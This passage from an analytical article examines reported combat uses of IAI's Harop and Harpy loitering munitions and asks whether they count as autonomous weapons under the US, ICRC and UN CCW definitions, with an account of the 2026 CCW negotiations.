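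Azerbaijan may have used the Harop again after the war. Brooks, who analyses combat footage for a video site, identified one in a film of a strike on a van covered in electronic warfare equipment. The film is probably from Azerbaijan's offensive of September 2023. It includes the view from the munition's camera, which is consistent with a Harop but also with several of its competitors.

### Israel in Syria

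On the night of 9–10 May 2018, after Iranian forces in Syria had fired about 20 rockets at Israeli positions on the Golan Heights, Israel attacked dozens of targets across Syria. The Israeli military then released ten seconds of video from a weapon diving at a Pantsir-S1, a Russian-made truck that carries anti-aircraft guns and missiles. Three soldiers stand beside the vehicle, and one runs towards it just before the impact. Lists of the Harop's successes often include this strike.

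The strike is well documented, but the Harop's connection to it is not. DFRLab's *#BreakingSyria* (2018) matched the video to Mezzeh military airport in Damascus and found a burn mark there in later satellite images. It also reported that the Israeli military said the camera belonged to a Spike NLOS, a long-range guided missile. The Aviationist's *The Israeli Air Force Has Just Released A Video Of A Pantsir-S1* (2018) considered the Delilah, an air-launched cruise missile that can also loiter, more likely because of the range and the aircraft reportedly involved. Corporal Frisk's *Pantsir taken out* (2018) noted that mentions of the Harop came mostly from pro-Assad social media accounts. The visible damage fits any of the three weapons, since all have fairly small warheads.

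An identification by the military that fired the weapon should count for more than guesses based on the footage, so the strike probably doesn't belong in the Harop's record.

An operator can steer all three weapons by camera, so the strike would not be a case of radar homing in any event. A former deputy commander of the Russian air force argued that the Pantsir must have been switched off or out of ammunition, or it would have stopped the missile. If it was off, that would also rule out radar homing. DFRLab found the Russian explanations unconvincing.

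The evidence for Harop use is somewhat better for a second strike on a Pantsir, on 21 January 2019. Israel again released video, and DFRLab's *#BreakingSyria* (2019) reported four people dead in the wider attack. An analyst quoted in Warrior Maven's *How Israel's Kamikaze Drones Are Causing Problems for Syria* thought the weapon was "likely" a Harop, though the article also allows for Delilah missiles and guided bombs. T-Intelligence, an open-source analysis site, reached the same view and credited the Harop with the 2018 strike as well. But it also states that the Harop carries no warhead, which is wrong and makes its identification of the weapon less credible.

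The next reported case was an Israeli naval attack on Syria. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, Israel set out to destroy Syria's heavy weapons before anyone else could take them. On 9 December, its missile ships attacked the ports of Latakia and Al-Bayda, where 15 Syrian naval vessels were docked, according to the IDF (2024). Israeli officers interviewed for JNS's *How Israel destroyed Assad’s Syrian Navy* said their ships first struck surface-to-air missile batteries to open a corridor for the air force, then sank all 15 vessels. The officers did not name the munition, and Naval News' *Israeli Navy destroys Syrian Fleet in Latakia* doesn't identify it either.

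The Dutch naval writer Jaime Karremann reported at the time that the Israeli navy had used the Harop at Latakia. The War Zone's *Israel Lays Waste To Syria’s Missile Boats* (2024) examined the Israeli footage and concluded that human operators had guided the weapons, but suggested that these were the naval Spike NLOS and the Green Dragon, a smaller IAI loitering munition. Watts and Bode list "Mini Harop" as another name for the Green Dragon, so a news report could easily confuse the two. A ship-launched Harop exists and would have suited the targets, so its use at Latakia is possible, but the footage fits the other two weapons at least as well.

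Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a Harop strike in Israel's fighting with Iran in 2025 or 2026. Israel has used so many kinds of drone and missile that an unidentified explosion, or footage from a weapon's nose camera, is not enough to show that it used a Harop against Iran.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India bombed targets in Pakistan early on 7 May 2025, in what it called Operation Sindoor. The following night, by India's account, Pakistan launched drones and missiles at military sites in northern and western India. On the morning of 8 May, according to India's Press Information Bureau, Indian forces attacked air defence radars and systems at several places in Pakistan. India claimed to have "neutralised" one at Lahore.

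Pakistan gave a different account of the same morning. Its military first announced that it had brought down 25 Harops with electronic means and gunfire (Dawn's *25 Israeli-made drones used by India in attempt to attack Pakistan*). Later that day, The Express Tribune's *Pakistan downs 29 Israeli-made Harop drones used by India* (2025) gave the figure as 29. On 9 May the information minister, Atta Tarar, added 48 from the previous night and that day, for a total of 77 (The Express Tribune's *Number of Indian drones downed by Pakistan reaches 77*, 2025).

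Pakistan's military spokesman acknowledged that one Harop had partly damaged a military facility near Lahore and injured four soldiers, and that another had killed one civilian and injured a second at Miano (Overt Defense's *Pakistan Claims Shootdowns Of 25 Indian Drones* (2025)). The death at Miano is the most specific report of a Harop killing a civilian, but it comes only from Pakistan. It is also hard to reconcile with Pakistan's claim, reported in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Drones, Long-Range Anti-radiation Missiles, and the Next Indo-Pakistan Crisis*, that it had neutralised every Indian drone except the one at Lahore. The drone at Miano may have fallen on its victims after the defenders hit it.

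India and Pakistan agree that Indian drones attacked air defences on 8 May and that at least one got through at Lahore, but they disagree about how much damage it did and how many others failed.

A total of 77 Harops destroyed is possible but high. If India had between 110 and 164, depending on whether it completed the purchase approved in 2019, Pakistan would have destroyed between nearly half and 70 per cent of them in about two days. India may have bought more since then. It also had other drones in the air, and a gun crew firing at a small aircraft at night cannot reliably identify the model.

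Wreckage can't establish how many Harops Pakistan brought down either, because every Harop ends up as debris whether or not anyone shoots it down. Jamming makes the count harder, because a jammed Harop may crash hours later and far from whoever jammed it. The War Zone's *India Launched Dozens Of Israeli-Made Harop Attack Drones, Pakistan Claims* described a video of apparent Harop remains and another of what looked like a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun firing at the drones, but the outlet could not verify Pakistan's claims. At most, we can conclude that Pakistan probably brought down a fair number of Harops, which would not be surprising, since a propeller aircraft is slow enough for old-fashioned guns to hit.

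It is also uncertain which weapon hit Lahore, and in this case the attack mode is in doubt. India owns both Harops and Harpys. DRDO's *Newspaper Clippings* (2025), a press digest from India's defence research organisation, includes a 9 May Economic Times headline reporting that the Indian military had used Harpys against the air defences. A report in the DRDO (2025) digest of 14 May instead credits Harops, and says some of them are "believed" to have destroyed Pakistani air defence systems. Pakistan has mentioned only Harops.

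If the headline is right that the weapon at Lahore was a Harpy, it may have found the radar and dived on it without anyone approving the attack. None of the other strikes described here is likely to have happened that way. A Harpy would have been the obvious choice against a working radar, but journalists constantly confuse it with the Harop, so a headline is weak evidence. Examining the nose would show which it was, because a Harop has a camera there. Little of the aircraft would survive a successful hit, so the better evidence is probably among the drones that Pakistan shot down.

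## Whether the Harop counts as an autonomous weapon

The standard Harop probably doesn't meet any of the three most useful definitions of an autonomous weapon, because an operator chooses the target, while the Harpy NG meets all three. No treaty in force defines the term, and the definitions differ mainly over weapons like the Mini Harpy, which can attack with or without an operator choosing the target.

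### Three definitions

Under the January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator could step in to stop it. The directive calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to attack only targets an operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, track them and steer the weapon to impact. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must select a semi-autonomous weapon's targets.

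The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons in 2021 as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile". The user therefore does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen.

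The third definition comes from a group of government experts working under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and components that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if a human set the target parameters beforehand and it only destroys objects.

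The experts reworked that wording until their final day, 4 September 2026. That afternoon their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how the group understood it, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. He said the description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its designers intended. A system falls outside the description when the people behind an attack determine the specific target, or a specific group such as a particular formation. Naming a class of targets and letting the system choose among them does not exclude it.

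| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | CCW expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harop, operator-guided | No: an operator selects the target | No: the user chooses the specific target | No: people determine the specific target |
| Harpy NG | Yes: it selects a radar without further input | Yes: its signal library is a target profile | Yes: it chooses within a class of radars |
| Mini Harpy | Yes, because it "can" attack alone | In its fully autonomous mode | Yes, because it "is capable of" attacking alone |

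### Which words decide the result

Under these definitions, the Harop is autonomous only if it selects its own targets. The aircraft flies itself, tracks the target and steers its own dive, but these functions do not make it autonomous. Nor would software that identified targets, provided the operator still chose among them. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Italy told the expert group on 31 August that a system must identify, select and engage targets by itself to qualify. Even if a Harop lost its data link during the dive and continued, it would be attacking a target that a person had chosen.

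The Harop would count as autonomous if it could dive on a target that its software had found, with the operator able only to stop it, because the US directive explicitly includes supervised weapons of that kind. IAI's sales material is vague about how much the software does, so the "no" in the table depends on the company's claim that an operator orders every attack. A Harop with a working radar-homing mode would also count, but the standard model almost certainly lacks one.

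The Harpy NG is much easier to classify. IAI could hardly argue that it falls outside the CCW description because it attacks equipment rather than people, since the December draft rules that argument out. The only real doubt concerns an attack on a single known radar. If a crew has located one battery and draws a small loiter area around it, it is unclear whether the crew has determined the specific target.

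On 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Norway said it understood the exemption strictly, as covering one highly individual target, such as a vehicle with a known number plate, or a group, such as a particular convoy on a particular road. It would not cover a target identified only as an enemy vehicle. The US directive makes a similar allowance for homing munitions when the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will meet only the selected targets. A Harpy NG might qualify on a short flight against an isolated radar. The case for this weakens the longer the weapon flies, because another radar of the same type could drive into the area and the weapon might attack that one instead.

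The Mini Harpy shows why diplomats spent days on minor-looking words in the CCW text. Israel wanted the text to describe components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage targets, and opposed going back to "can". Under Israel's wording, an owner could have argued that the Mini Harpy's purpose is to show targets to an operator and that full autonomy is a secondary feature. The chair's reading rules out that argument, but it leaves a question open because a weapon's capability stays the same even when people determine the target in a particular attack. If an operator looks at a radar through the Mini Harpy's camera and approves the strike, people have determined the target, but the weapon is still capable of attacking alone. The chair's remarks favour counting it as an autonomous weapon. The ICRC's definition fits more naturally if we apply it to each mode separately.

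These distinctions could soon have practical effects in the United States. Under the 2023 directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. If the Pentagon bought either weapon through IAI's partnership with Palladyne, a Harpy would presumably need that review, but an operator-guided Harop would not.

### The case for letting a weapon hunt radars

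Calling a weapon autonomous does not make it unlawful. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and defenders of radar-homing weapons can argue that this is unusually easy with air defence radars, which are military objects by nature and emit distinctive signals. A seeker that recognises such a signal may well make fewer mistakes than a tired operator trying to identify a target from an indistinct thermal image.

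Air forces have fired anti-radiation missiles since the Vietnam War, and governments generally accept them as lawful. On this view, the Harpy NG is a slower anti-radiation missile that can loiter before attacking.

The cancelled American LOCAAS project shows how much the choice of target matters. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System was a small jet-powered munition that Lockheed Martin developed for the US Air Force in the 1990s and early 2000s. It was meant to search an area with a laser sensor, compare the shapes of vehicles with a stored library and attack a match. The Harpy uses the same logic, but shape is much poorer evidence than a radar signal, since a truck carrying a missile launcher looks much like any other truck. The United States dropped the project in the mid-2000s without fielding it. The later US directive allows autonomous weapons, so the cancellation was not a rejection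 of autonomy in principle. Still, it makes sense that radar-hunting weapons entered service before one that had to tell vehicles apart by shape.

### Why a military target is not enough

The comparison with anti-radiation missiles is weakest on the time between launch and impact. A pilot usually fires one at a radar the aircraft has already detected, and the missile arrives within minutes, so the pilot has a fair idea of what it will hit. A Harpy NG crew may launch before any radar is transmitting. During a nine-hour flight, a truck-mounted radar travelling at 50 km/h could arrive from 450 km away and park somewhere the crew never considered.

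The seeker also cannot detect the people who work in and around a radar. Soldiers operating one are generally lawful targets, but civilians nearby are not. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and someone has to make that comparison for a specific place and time. The commander who launches a Harpy NG does not know the exact target, place or time.

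This seems to be the strongest objection, and the argument from distinctive signals doesn't answer it. Keeping the flight short and over an area where civilians are very unlikely to be can answer it, because the commander can then judge the risk without knowing which radar the weapon will find.

SIPRI similarly suggested in a 2017 report that the acceptability of such weapons should depend on the size of the area, the loiter time and whether a human supervises the attack. These criteria are more useful than asking only whether a weapon is autonomous, because they distinguish a Harpy NG that spends twenty minutes over a military range from one that spends nine hours over a suburb. They would also restrain the use of the Mini Harpy, since its owner could justify a larger area or a longer flight by keeping an operator watching.

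### Whether an operator's approval is enough

In *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023), Bode and Watts argue that many loitering munitions stay outside the category of autonomous weapons because an operator must approve the strike, but that this approval can become nominal. If software finds the target and recommends an attack, the operator may lack the time or information to do anything except agree, yet the weapon would still pass the legal test.

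The Harop's operator is under little time pressure before the dive, so the approval is less likely to be nominal. If the target is a runway or a known command post, people have probably chosen it before launch with better information than the video provides.

The argument is stronger when the target is moving or unfamiliar, especially if fuel is running low. If the software has drawn a box around a vehicle and labelled it, an operator needs more confidence to reject the suggestion than to accept it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. In its December draft, the expert group asks states to reduce this bias as far as possible.

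Bode and Watts identify a real risk for the Harop, but there is no public evidence of how often it occurs. Investigators would need records of how long operators looked, what the software showed them and how often they refused a target, and neither IAI nor any army has published them. For example, an operator probably guided the weapon that hit the bus in 2016, but nobody outside Azerbaijan can tell how long the operator studied the bus first.

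Campaigners tend to group IAI's weapons together. *Slippery Slope*, a 2019 report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, cites IAI's loitering munitions as evidence that the arms industry is moving towards weapons that select their own targets. That is a fair description of the Harpy NG and the Mini Harpy, but the Harop is a poor example because an operator makes the decision that was automatic in the original Harpy. PAX's broader worry is still reasonable, since the later Harpy NG suggests that a manufacturer can replace a human decision with an automatic one fairly easily.

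### Israel, India and the countries they have armed or attacked

Israel holds in the CCW that the essential question is who determines the target. On 1 September 2026 it objected to a proposal under which a system would fall outside the description of an autonomous weapon only if people had determined both the specific target and "the moment of engagement". Israel argued that once people have determined the target, a human has already made the critical judgement. That position clearly excludes the operator-guided Harop. It would also support the case for excluding a Harpy NG sent against one known radar, since its crew cannot know when the radar will switch on.

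India appears to agree with Israel on timing. China told the group that some weapons dating back to the First World War wait for a trigger, so their users cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. Adding that condition would bring in many weapons that nobody considers autonomous. China said India had expressed the same idea. India has held more broadly that a binding treaty is premature, and in December 2023 it voted against the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while Israel abstained. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Lex International, a Geneva group that funds work on policy issues, named India, Israel, the United States and Russia among the main opponents of treaty negotiations.

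Pakistan and Armenia, which have both faced the Harop, took different positions on the draft. Pakistan joined nearly 40 states in a statement that it was a sufficient basis for negotiations. On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Armenia regretted that the revised text did not address transfers of military technology with autonomous capabilities, or the risk of their diversion, but it did not name IAI or Azerbaijan.

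### What the CCW decided in 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. It recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse the agreed elements and decide how the work should continue, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Turkey was satisfied that the elements created no new legal obligations. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiations.

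The Review Conference met in Geneva in November. By its midpoint, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the CCW works by consensus, so even a large majority cannot overrule a state that objects. The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference instead asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

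Accounts differ on who was responsible for the lack of a binding treaty. The Guardian emphasised Russia's objections, while *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reported that the United States and Israel opposed a treaty as well. Mills gives 2028 as the date for the next result. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that diplomats could not agree on a specific negotiating mandate.

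### What the proposals would allow

None of this restricts the Harop as an autonomous weapon when an operator guides it. The ordinary laws of war still apply to every attack with it, and they include the duty to take precautions to spare civilians.

The Harpy NG would probably remain legal too. The December draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It also calls on states to restrict the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements, but sets no figures. The Harpy NG's signal library already restricts its targets, its programmed patrol area restricts where it operates, and its single warhead restricts it to one engagement. The draft calls for a way to deactivate the weapon "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism, so the Harpy NG's programmed crash might be enough even without an operator who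 can abort.

Its users would have more trouble meeting the draft's call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A commander could plausibly claim to have exercised that judgement before a short mission over empty ground, but the claim would be much harder to defend for a long flight over a town. The same limits would apply to a Mini Harpy attacking alone.

The ICRC would go further. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, in situations where no civilians are present. It also wants a human to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene in time. The Harpy NG meets the condition about targets, but its published attack sequence doesn't include a human supervisor. IAI would have to add a data link and an abort function, or its customers would have to stop using the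 weapon. The Mini Harpy could comply more easily because IAI says an operator can abort even a fully autonomous attack.

The Holy See asked the expert group to prohibit any autonomous weapon whose use could be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths. That would rule out using a Harpy NG against a radar beside a block of flats, even if the military advantage were large.

Export is the least restricted activity. The December draft would have required states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair removed that paragraph on 3 September because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which they associated with treaties. Keeping the paragraph would have made little difference to IAI, since an army can use a Harpy NG lawfully in at least some places.
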